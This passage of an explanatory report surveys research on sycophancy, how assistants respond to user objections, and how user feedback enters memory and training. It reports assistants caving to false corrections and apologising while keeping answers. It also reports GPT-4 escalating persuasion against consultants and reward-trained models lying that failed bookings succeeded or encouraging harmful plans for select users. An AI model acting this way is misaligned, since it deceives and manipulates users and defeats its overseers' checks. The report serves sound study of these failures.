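| Contradiction, rated correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Contradiction, rated incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, rated correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, rated incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument. The simulated user was meant to hold the same view, but it explained why the argument fails, using expert knowledge that the real user had shown no sign of having.

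A test built on this simulator would overestimate how often users object to errors an assistant makes by agreeing with them, giving 58% when the real figure was 12%. It would also overestimate how informative each objection is. The likelihood ratio for endorsements would be 3.6, so an objection would raise the chance of error from 20% to 47%, rather than to 30% as with real users.

The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the main correctness judge belongs to the same model family as the simulator and may share its mistakes. But the pattern also appeared when Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, judged the contradictions. The simulator pushed back after 25% of the contradictions that Claude labeled correct and 50% of those it labeled incorrect.

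Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did object more after contradictions, and the increase was about as large as in real users, but they objected far too often overall. The Sonnet version objected after half of all contradictions. Like GPT-6 Luna, both also objected more when the assistant was wrong.

Instructions only partly solve the problem. When Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, an answer's correctness still affected its objections, though less than before. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, cite earlier research in which simulated users showed "superhuman" knowledge and struggled to stay within the limits set on their knowledge.

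Simulated users can also make an assistant look better by being too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in customer-service tasks. The simulated users tended to volunteer all the relevant information at the start, keep cooperating when the assistant made errors, and never become frustrated. Assistants completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users.

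### When the world supplies a check

Programmers, who have error messages to go by, often object to an assistant's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, assistants that can edit files and run commands. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back on the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. In some of these cases, they were reporting that something had failed. Much of the remaining pushback may have been about taste or changing plans, since the most common type of user kept a steady goal but corrected details meticulously.

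Among the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, visible failures were also most closely associated with software development. They point out that code is easy to verify and that the people asking about it are often experts who are willing to object. But people sometimes object even when answers are hard to check. Biswas and Lin identified the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned or disputed answers most. The share of such conversations was 14.0% in technical help, 12.4% in information seeking and 5.2% in writing.

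A check mainly helps by making objections more reliable, even if it does not make them more frequent. Suppose users report a failure after 40% of faulty programs and 2% of sound ones. These rates are invented but plausible for a crash, because a sound program seldom crashes. The likelihood ratio would be 20, and one report would raise the chance of a fault from 20% to 83%. An objection to a historical claim might sound just as confident, but if its ratio were near the 1.23 that Huang's figures give for contradictions, it would hardly change the odds that the claim is wrong.

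Even in programming, users can report only the faults they can see, and security flaws are often hard to see. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code that developers saved. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when an agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written it themselves. Yet users pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote.

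Wrong answers to many other questions, such as points of history, never produce anything like an error message. Personal advice does have consequences, but they are hard to interpret. A person who turns down a job on an assistant's advice will never find out how the job would have gone. In such cases users resemble the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never saw the true answers and did not learn to distrust a bad advisor.

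An assistant can partly make up for this by pointing users to evidence they can inspect. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the word patterns used to detect such appeals also matched other phrases, and the second may be too low, because the saved transcripts did not always preserve links. Even so, users often read that an authority supported a claim without being given a direct way to look it up. A link to the statute would let a tenant who opened it compare "30 days" with the law itself.

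## What assistants do when a user objects

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant to give 30 days' notice, and the tenant replies, "No, it's 60." The tenant may be right or wrong, and the assistant may change its answer or keep it. That gives four outcomes:

| | The assistant changes its answer | The assistant keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | It revises rightly | It argues against a valid correction |
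| The user is wrong | It gives way wrongly | It holds its ground rightly |

Sometimes, when a user objects, the assistant replaces one false figure with another. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes how a chatbot can admit an error and then make a new one.

### When a reply carries information

The tenant can see whether the assistant changed its answer, but not who was right. The reply is evidence of who was right only if the assistant changes its answer more often when users are right than when they are wrong. The table compares three hypothetical assistants, assuming a 50% chance that the user is right before the assistant replies.

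| Assistant | Changes its answer when the user is right | Changes its answer when the user is wrong | Chance the user is right after a change | Chance the user is right after no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs evidence | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

The tenant learns nothing from the response of either the agreeable assistant or the stubborn one, although the two behave in opposite ways. When the third assistant changes its answer, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8, so even odds that the tenant was right become odds of eight to one.

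A reply can depend on evidence if the user supplies some, for instance by quoting the statute, or if the assistant looks up the law or works through the question again. Even a bare "are you sure?" may therefore lead to a real correction.

An assistant's response to an objection can also depend on how educated it takes the user to be. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* tested Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, on 1,000 school maths problems. In one, a woman has 16 eggs a day, uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. The model correctly answers 18, and the user says, without giving a reason, that it should be 22. The model adopted the user's wrong answers 62% of the time. This rose to 97% when the experimenter altered the model's internal activity so that it treated the user as educated, and fell to 39% when it treated the user as uneducated. Deferring to an expert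 can be sensible when a claim is hard to check, but the model had already solved these problems correctly. When the model was wrong and the user was right, it nearly always accepted corrections from "educated" users and resisted those from "uneducated" users more.

Training an assistant to stand firm could make it worse at accepting valid corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers without offering any information. When the models had too little space to finish their reasoning, the same tendency determined whether they gave up right answers and wrong ones, and suppressing one suppressed the other. With more space, the two behaviors were no longer linked, and in most settings the models corrected themselves more than they caved. By contrast, telling one model, Qwen3-4B, not to change its answer without a reason barely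 reduced how often it caved (from 7.9% to 7.3%).

### Apologising and keeping the answer

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how 14 language models respond to objections. It defines epistemic authority as a model's claim to knowledge, competence or the right to give advice. Each model answered 210 questions once, on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, divided equally between facts, explanations and advice. The researchers then paired each answer with different objections, so that differences between the final replies would come from the objection.

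The objections were of six kinds. The user said that the claim was false, that it had no evidence behind it, that the model was not competent, that the answer contradicted established knowledge, that the model had no right to advise, or that the advice could do harm. Each came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Not every objection suits every question (only advice can be harmful advice), and the combinations that made sense came to 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. A language model then labelled each reply in four ways, which Alnasser and colleagues call layers:

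| Layer | What it records | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | What happened to the original claim | Kept 65.0%, modified 18.4%, abandoned 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Authority positioning | Whom the reply treats as the authority | The model 75%, an outside expert or source about 15%, the user about 10% |
| Social strategy | How the reply handles the disagreement | Validates the user 85.1%, neutral 12.6%, resists 2.3% |
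| Evidential support | What the reply offers in support | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%, a bare assertion or vague appeal to authority 32.1% |

The assistants usually replied in an agreeable tone but kept the original claim. One model said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user said this seemed incorrect, it replied that the user was right, gave 1989 again and apologised for the error.

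About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim, compared with 68% of the replies without one. An apology is therefore only slight evidence that the answer has changed. Stronger objections drew more apologies (42% of replies, against 22.5% for mild ones). A tenant who expects 30 days and reads "You're right, I'm sorry for the confusion, the period is 60 days" may think the assistant has conceded. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites some guidelines on this problem for writers of teaching materials, which recommend direct wording such as "This is incorrect".

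Models kept their claims more often when users questioned the evidence than when they made other objections. On advice questions, models kept their claims 9.4 percentage points more often than average when users questioned the evidence, and 6.7 points less often when users told them they had no right to advise. But the same objection could have opposite effects on different models. When users flatly said that a fact was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 points more often than usual, while the small model DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25 points less often. Overall, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%, though the differences between models did not follow their general capability.

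Models also referred the user to someone else in 28% of replies about advice, but in only 6% about facts and 3% about explanations. The share was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, where there is an obvious professional to consult. For a tenant, a referral can be the most useful reply, because a housing lawyer may have evidence the assistant didn't influence. But it can also be a way to end the discussion. One model had suggested ibuprofen and similar drugs for frequent migraines, and after an objection it withdrew the suggestion and said it was not authorised to give medical advice.

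Alnasser and colleagues had the first answers to the fact questions checked by two other models, which rated about 96% of the answers correct. A model that dropped its claim on those questions was therefore nearly always wrong to do so. The study is much weaker evidence about valid corrections, because few of these answers were wrong and the objections were templates that offered no evidence. A user who quotes the relevant statute might get quite different replies. The labels are also more reliable on whether a model kept or dropped its claim than on how far it modified it, which human annotators often disagreed about too.

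### Pressure over several turns

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies on the same nine scenes, each made up of four prewritten messages in which a user presses harder each time. In two scenes, the user insists on something false, either that 5 × 9 is 54 or that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. In others, the user wants a document the model should not write, such as a doctor's note for an invented illness, or wants encouragement for a bad plan. Parikh decided beforehand what position the model should keep in each scene, and counted a model as folding if it gave up that position in any reply.

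Newer and more capable models folded less. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on a general capability index was −0.64 in the first three scenes and −0.69 in the six Parikh later added as a replication (−1 would mean that the more capable model always folded less). More capable models also tend to be newer, so the data cannot show whether capability or recency matters. Earlier research had found that sycophancy increased with model size.

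Models sometimes folded without accepting a falsehood. They folded in 83% of runs of a scene in which a student is leaving the last semester of nursing school to run an online shop. GPT-6 Sol warned the student twice. When the student asked it to just be happy for them, it said it was and apologised for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counts this as a fold but adds that a reasonable person might do the same and that the model said nothing false. In the scene about boiling water, where the dispute was over a fact, models folded in only 12% of runs.

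Four scripted messages are a fairly gentle test, so that figure is less reassuring than it looks. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user read each reply, chose one of 24 tactics and made a new argument, and was not allowed to concede. It defended a false factual assumption in one set of 100 conversations and a stereotype in another. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the user's false belief as a general truth, without conditions.

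| Model | False fact: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position at first. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than they defend facts because developers train them specifically not to endorse stereotypes, but do not give them equivalent training to hold on to a correct fact.

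Much of the gap between these results and Parikh's probably comes from the simulated user's ability to adapt. When Tang and colleagues used fixed scripts instead, DeepSeek's collapse rate after five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have saved emotional appeals for moments when the model's position was already weakening. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the final figures better indicate how far models can be pushed than how often they give way in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, but a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with it 88% of the time.

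Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning at the point where models gave in to users. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where a model gave in, depending on the model and the type of question. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model arrives at its reply, but this evidence suggests that users usually changed what the model said without changing what it would otherwise treat as true.

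How a model responds to one objection doesn't predict well how it responds to several. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super gave in least often at first, in 24% of cases, but it got worse in 32% when the pressure continued with a counter-argument. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small recovered in about half of cases.

These tests mostly concern users who are wrong. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly before the pressure began, and in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) the user insists on an answer three times without giving a sound reason. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on such a test, but it would also reject a tenant's valid correction.

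### When the assistant argues back

An assistant that keeps a wrong answer may also persuade the user to accept it. News reports in 2026 called this "persuasion bombing" and attributed it to *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) staff by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from Kellogg's business school at MIT. BCG employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied 72 people who tried to check the model's output by questioning it or pointing out inconsistencies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample as 244 consultants, which probably includes those who did not try to check the output.

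The model's replies escalated in three steps. It first produced more statistics and analysis to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

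Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. The second objection matters more here because, if several brands were defensible investments, a model that kept its choice was not necessarily rejecting a valid correction. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The researchers observed how hard each consultant pushed but did not assign it, so evasive answers may have led some consultants to push harder.

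The pattern extends beyond GPT-4. Alnasser and colleagues found that newer models also apologise while keeping the claim, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, models told to argue for a falsehood often talked people out of correct answers. If a consultant asks the model to justify its conclusion, it will usually do so even when the conclusion is unsound. Walsh advises users to check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral answers, and have a second AI system criticise the first. A second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake, and two models trained on the same outdated web pages may both give the outdated figure of 30 days.

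### What a user learns from a reversal

When an assistant says "You're right, it's 60 days", the tenant may feel that a second source has confirmed the figure. The strength of that confirmation depends on how readily the assistant would have agreed to a wrong figure. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B abandoned a right answer 7.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 13.4% of the time. If these are shares of its right and wrong first answers, respectively, a reversal is about 1.7 times as likely when the first answer was wrong as when it was right. A reversal would then raise the probability that the first answer was wrong from 50% to 63%.

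On many factual questions, the assistant's first answer is much more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 960 of 1,000 first answers are right, as in the fact questions that Alnasser and colleagues used, and users object to all 1,000. An assistant that weighs evidence as well as the third one in the invented example would give up 96 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so only 25% of its reversals would be justified. Real users object somewhat more often to wrong answers than to right ones, and at the rates Huang found for contradictions, the justified share would rise to between 29% and 39%. It would be higher on subjects where the assistant is often out of date, which may include notice periods.

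The reasons an assistant gives for a reversal are more useful than the reversal itself. If it cites the section of the law that changed, the tenant can read that section. The tenant can also start a new conversation and ask again without mentioning a figure. If the assistant goes back to 30 days, and the product saved nothing from the first conversation, the assistant reversed in response to the objection and its underlying belief has not changed. If it answers 60 days, that is mildly encouraging but not independent evidence.

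A sycophantic reversal doesn't change the model's weights, so it corrects nothing beyond that conversation, even when the user is right. The assistant repeats the figure a tenant supplies whether or not it matches the law, and a tenant who was wrong leaves more confident in the mistake.

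## How objections enter memory and training

A tenant's objection can change an assistant's answer within a conversation, but it corrects the assistant only if the change lasts beyond that conversation. A developer can save a note in the assistant's memory of the user, use ratings as a reward when training the next model, or train the model on users' replies. Each method loses part of the objection, often including how the user knew the right answer.

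| Route | What the system records | Whose answers change | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note drawn from the conversation | That user's | Often the source of the claim and how sure the user was |
| Ratings as a reward | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Everyone's, in the next version | The reason for the rating |
| Training on replies | The answer and the user's next message | Everyone's, or one person's if the model is personal | Whatever the user finds out later |

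### Notes in memory

A model reads its stored notes before it answers, so their effect depends on how far text in its context can change its answers. Geng and colleagues measured this by asking a model a question, giving it a task, and then asking the question again with the whole task still in its context.

In some tasks, another model argued with the tested model for up to ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 risky requests that an assistant might refuse. In others, the tested model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic online, without anyone trying to persuade it. The questions for these tasks came from surveys on subjects such as gun control. The table shows the share of stated positions that changed, followed in brackets by the share of actions that changed, such as which tool the model chose.

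| Model | After a debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After its own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% (40.6%) | 72.7% (43.3%) | 13.5% (10.1%) | 1.7% (9.9%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% (40.0%) | 27.2% (37.8%) | 18.4% (17.8%) | 10.6% (14.9%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% (23.9%) | 37.8% (25.0%) | 12.2% (9.1%) | 10.1% (8.1%) |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% (23.3%) | 10.8% (24.7%) |

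Some answers would change even without a task, because models choose their words partly at random. But AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the answers shifted in consistent directions. Conservative texts, for example, made models more conservative.

Assistants' stated positions changed early in a conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on. An assistant might therefore agree that the notice period is 60 days and still write 30 days in the tenant's letter.

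Deleting one sentence may also not be enough to remove an influence. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its position 83% to 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, compared with 90% when it read them in full. A text's general slant seems to matter as well as its directly relevant claims.

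Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so the results show how easily a model's position moves but can't show whether it moves towards the truth. The researchers measured the shifts immediately and did not test how long they last. A one-line note is much weaker than ten rounds of argument, but the assistant reads it again in every later conversation.

A saved note can also spoil a check. A tenant who doubts the assistant's reversal can ask again in a new conversation, but if the product has stored "notice period: 30 days", the new answer may only repeat the tenant's own claim. A note such as "the tenant says 30 days, source unknown" would at least preserve the uncertainty.

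Stored feedback doesn't necessarily help with new requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, gave the model Qwen3-8B access to past conversations in which simulated users had criticised its answers. On new tasks, it scored 49.2 on average without memory and lower, between 43.0 and 47.5, with four memory systems. The test did not cover cases where the same user asks the same question again, and memory may still work well there.

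### Ratings turned into a reward

A rating used in training affects more people than a note saved in memory, but it contains less information. In reinforcement learning, a developer can turn a thumbs-up into a higher score and a thumbs-down into a lower one. The score doesn't show whether a tenant who gave the rating had read the law or only the assistant's previous answer.

Training a model on user feedback can go badly wrong, as an early experiment showed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the new model talked to more simulated users, and their ratings were used to train the next one.

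In one setting, a customer wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The customer could not see the failure and tended to react badly if told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful plans, and only 2% of them would reward it for doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

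Two remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour largely remained even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also used another model to filter out bad conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to talk customers out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change.

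Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what ratings from such users can teach a model but doesn't measure how often real users' ratings teach the same thing. They cite a study in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead those people.

About five months later, OpenAI had a problem with user ratings in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other reward signals covered things like correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged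 them to act impulsively.

Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's own tests looked good, though none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company finished releasing the model on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

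The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company has no evidence that this happens broadly. Users also helped correct the assistant, since their feedback was among the signals the company watched that weekend. Flattery is easy to notice, especially for people who remember how the assistant talked a week earlier, but a wrong notice period in an otherwise normal answer would be much harder to spot.

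OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that pleases users at first and annoys them later, but it would not help with errors they never discover, such as a wrong answer about history. The company's other changes rely less on users' approval. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' reactions look good.

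### Training on the user's next message

A user's written reply contains much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and self-distillation from user interactions is meant to use all of it. As in the earlier example of whether water is wet, the method compares the probability the model assigns to each token of the original answer before and after it reads the user's reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities as the training signal:

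*A*ᵢ = log [ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *b*ᵢ) ÷ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *b*ᵢ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a token, *y*ᵢ is that token, *b*ᵢ stands for the tokens before it in the answer, *x* is the conversation so far and *o* is the user's reply. The signal is positive if the reply makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it changes nothing.

Suppose the assistant writes "You must give 30 days' notice" and the tenant replies "No, it's 60." The token "30" might have a probability of 70% before the reply and 7% after it (these numbers are invented). Its signal is then log(0.07 ÷ 0.70), or about −2.3. The token "notice" might stay at 95%, so its signal is zero. Training then makes "30" less likely and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. The lost probability goes to other figures, including 60.

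The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which gave them roughly 50,000 pairs of an answer and the user's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. The conversations came from a collection selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. For comparison, the researchers also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations picked at random.

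| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge model prefers the answer) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

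The gains are modest, but the training data needed no paid labels. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. These models seem to learn more from users' replies about how people want answers written than about facts, although the score for knowledge and reasoning also rose a little with the selected conversations.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference. Further training can therefore reverse what a model has learned in its weights, provided somebody objects to it.

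### When the user learned the answer from the assistant

The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that training favours what the user values rests on an idealised model of the user. Each user has a hidden *reward*, a score for how good an answer is by that user's standards, and chooses replies in a way that reveals this score. The language model, for its part, interprets a reply as Bayes' rule would. Under these assumptions, the average training signal for a whole answer *y* is

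*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

where *r* is the user's reward and *Z* is a normalising term.

Suppose a tenant learned "30 days" from an earlier version of the assistant. The new version correctly says 60, and the tenant replies "No, it's 30." If *r* means what the tenant approves of while reading, the assumption holds because the reply fully reveals *r*, but the method trains the model towards the wrong figure. If *r* means what the tenant wants, which is to leave without owing another month's rent, the assumption fails because the right answer has the higher reward and the reply doesn't reveal this.

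Such a reply does more harm the more readily the model gives way to it, so the sycophancy that a user sees in conversation also affects training. A model that drops a correct answer whenever somebody objects will also give that answer a low probability when it rescores it after reading the reply, and training will then update the model's weights to make the answer less likely. The instruction to "use this to guide your answer", which introduces the reply, may strengthen this effect.

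The notice-period example shows how large the effect could be. After long reliance on the assistant, the wrong answer drew 8 objections per 1,000 tenants and the right one drew 98. The table compares an agreeable model, which treats every objection as correct, with one that can usually identify false ones. The probabilities are again invented.

| Model | Answer | Objections | Probability of the figure before and after reading an objection | Signal per objection | Total signal |
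|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 30 days (wrong) | 8 | 70% → 7% | −2.3 | −18 |
| Agreeable | 60 days (right) | 98 | 70% → 7% | −2.3 | −226 |
| Recognises false objections | 30 days (wrong) | 8 | 70% → 7% | −2.3 | −18 |
| Recognises false objections | 60 days (right) | 98 | 70% → 63% | −0.1 | −10 |

Training pushes the agreeable model away from the right answer twelve times as hard as from the wrong one. It pushes the other model harder away from the wrong answer, even though that answer draws far fewer objections. But "No, it's 30" and "No, it's 60" look equally plausible, so the model can identify the correct objection only if it has already learned the law or can look it up.

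Satisfied tenants don't offset this. If a tenant reads "30 days" and replies "Now write the letter", the signal is close to zero. The researchers found that unrelated replies sometimes gave a slightly positive signal, mainly for tokens the model had been unsure about, so training could make an undisputed wrong figure slightly more likely. If the tenant leaves without replying, there is nothing to train on.

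The benchmark gains don't show how serious this is. The people in WildChat were talking to early versions of ChatGPT, so most had probably formed their expectations elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that the method alone cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model. They suggest that the instruction introducing the reply could include principles for interpreting it. A principle such as "check factual corrections before accepting them" might help, if the model has something to check them against.

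### Choosing which replies to learn from

Users' replies can be poor training data even when the users mean well. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers to replace ones that users had complained about. They gave it the complaint for some answers and only the original request for others. They then trained two smaller models on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations in each training run.

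When the complaints came from WildChat, Vicuna-7B scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, after learning from answers that addressed the complaint (6.9) than after learning from answers that ignored it (6.4). On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, learning from answers that addressed the complaint lowered the model's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while learning from answers that ignored it raised the score to 28.0.

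One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. However, an AI judge gave the scores, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can miss improvements that users asked for. The result is also only indirectly relevant to self-distillation, which adjusts the tokens of the original answer rather than training on a rewritten one.

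Li and colleagues argue that a user's reply often contains several kinds of feedback, which should not all change the model in the same way. Their method splits each reply into parts and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needs, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is an improvement that suits this request but not all others, such as a kitchen analogy. "Null" is anything that gives no reliable direction, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

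The method then trains two small sets of extra weights. One learns the Fixes through a form of self-distillation, which changes how the model answers by default. The other determines whether each finished answer needs a further improvement of the Spec kind. The method does not learn from the Null parts.

On tasks with simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training, 49.6 after plain self-distillation on whole replies and 55.9 with the selective method. Ministral3-14B scored 49.8, 48.7 and 53.2 under the same three conditions. Gains from real feedback were smaller. In a collection of real conversations, Qwen sorted only 19% of the parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. Feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to use fully in half of the tasks with real users, compared with 97% of those with simulated users.

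This sorting would help with the tenant whose signed agreement allows 30 days. Treating that tenant's objection as a Spec could keep the assistant from giving everyone the 30-day figure.

Sorting objections this way wouldn't reliably stop a false correction. Strictly, "No, it's 30" should count as Null when the legal figure is 60, because no valid answer could satisfy it. But the model does the sorting, and if it doesn't have the correct figure, it may well classify the objection as a Fix and learn 30 as a default.

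### When users cannot see the result

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is the closest test of feedback from users without independent evidence. It followed small models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each model worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The judge could be the true outcome, the model itself, or a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

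Some models worked in a simulated online shop, where the user could see whether a purchase was right. A model that trained on true outcomes improved its score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. Models that judged their own work improved almost as fast at first, but their average score fell back to 27 after two weeks. Leaving users out therefore does not solve the problem if nothing else checks the work.

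A few informed reactions could be enough. When simple users reacted plainly to the result, a model that read their reactions accepted at most seven attempts per life in two weeks. Even so, four of the five lives ended between 34 and 59 points.

More realistic users caused problems because they were polite. One shopper thanked the assistant warmly for trying, even though it had bought nothing, and left. The model that interpreted users' reactions counted such thanks as success. Three of five lives learned from failures like this on their first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points, and never recovered.

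An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of its five lives did nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, for reasons the experiment could not establish.

Kongsilp then moved the improved version to a customer-service test in which customers could not see the database that recorded whether a request had succeeded. The model correctly identified the customers' gratitude, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. After a month of training on those conversations, the larger of the two assistants completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Interpreting the replies more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know that the assistant had failed.

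Kongsilp ran only three lives for each condition in this test. Assistants that learned from true outcomes also got worse overall, from 23% to 13%, so customers' reactions did not cause all of the decline. The contrast was clearer on airline requests, which both groups had practised. Training on true outcomes raised the larger assistant's success on these requests from 28% to 35%, while training on customers' reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%. The test used very small models and simulated customers, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants.

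The customers lacked information about the result, whereas the tenants have a definite but false expectation. The tenants may therefore do more damage, because they accept wrong answers and also object to right ones.

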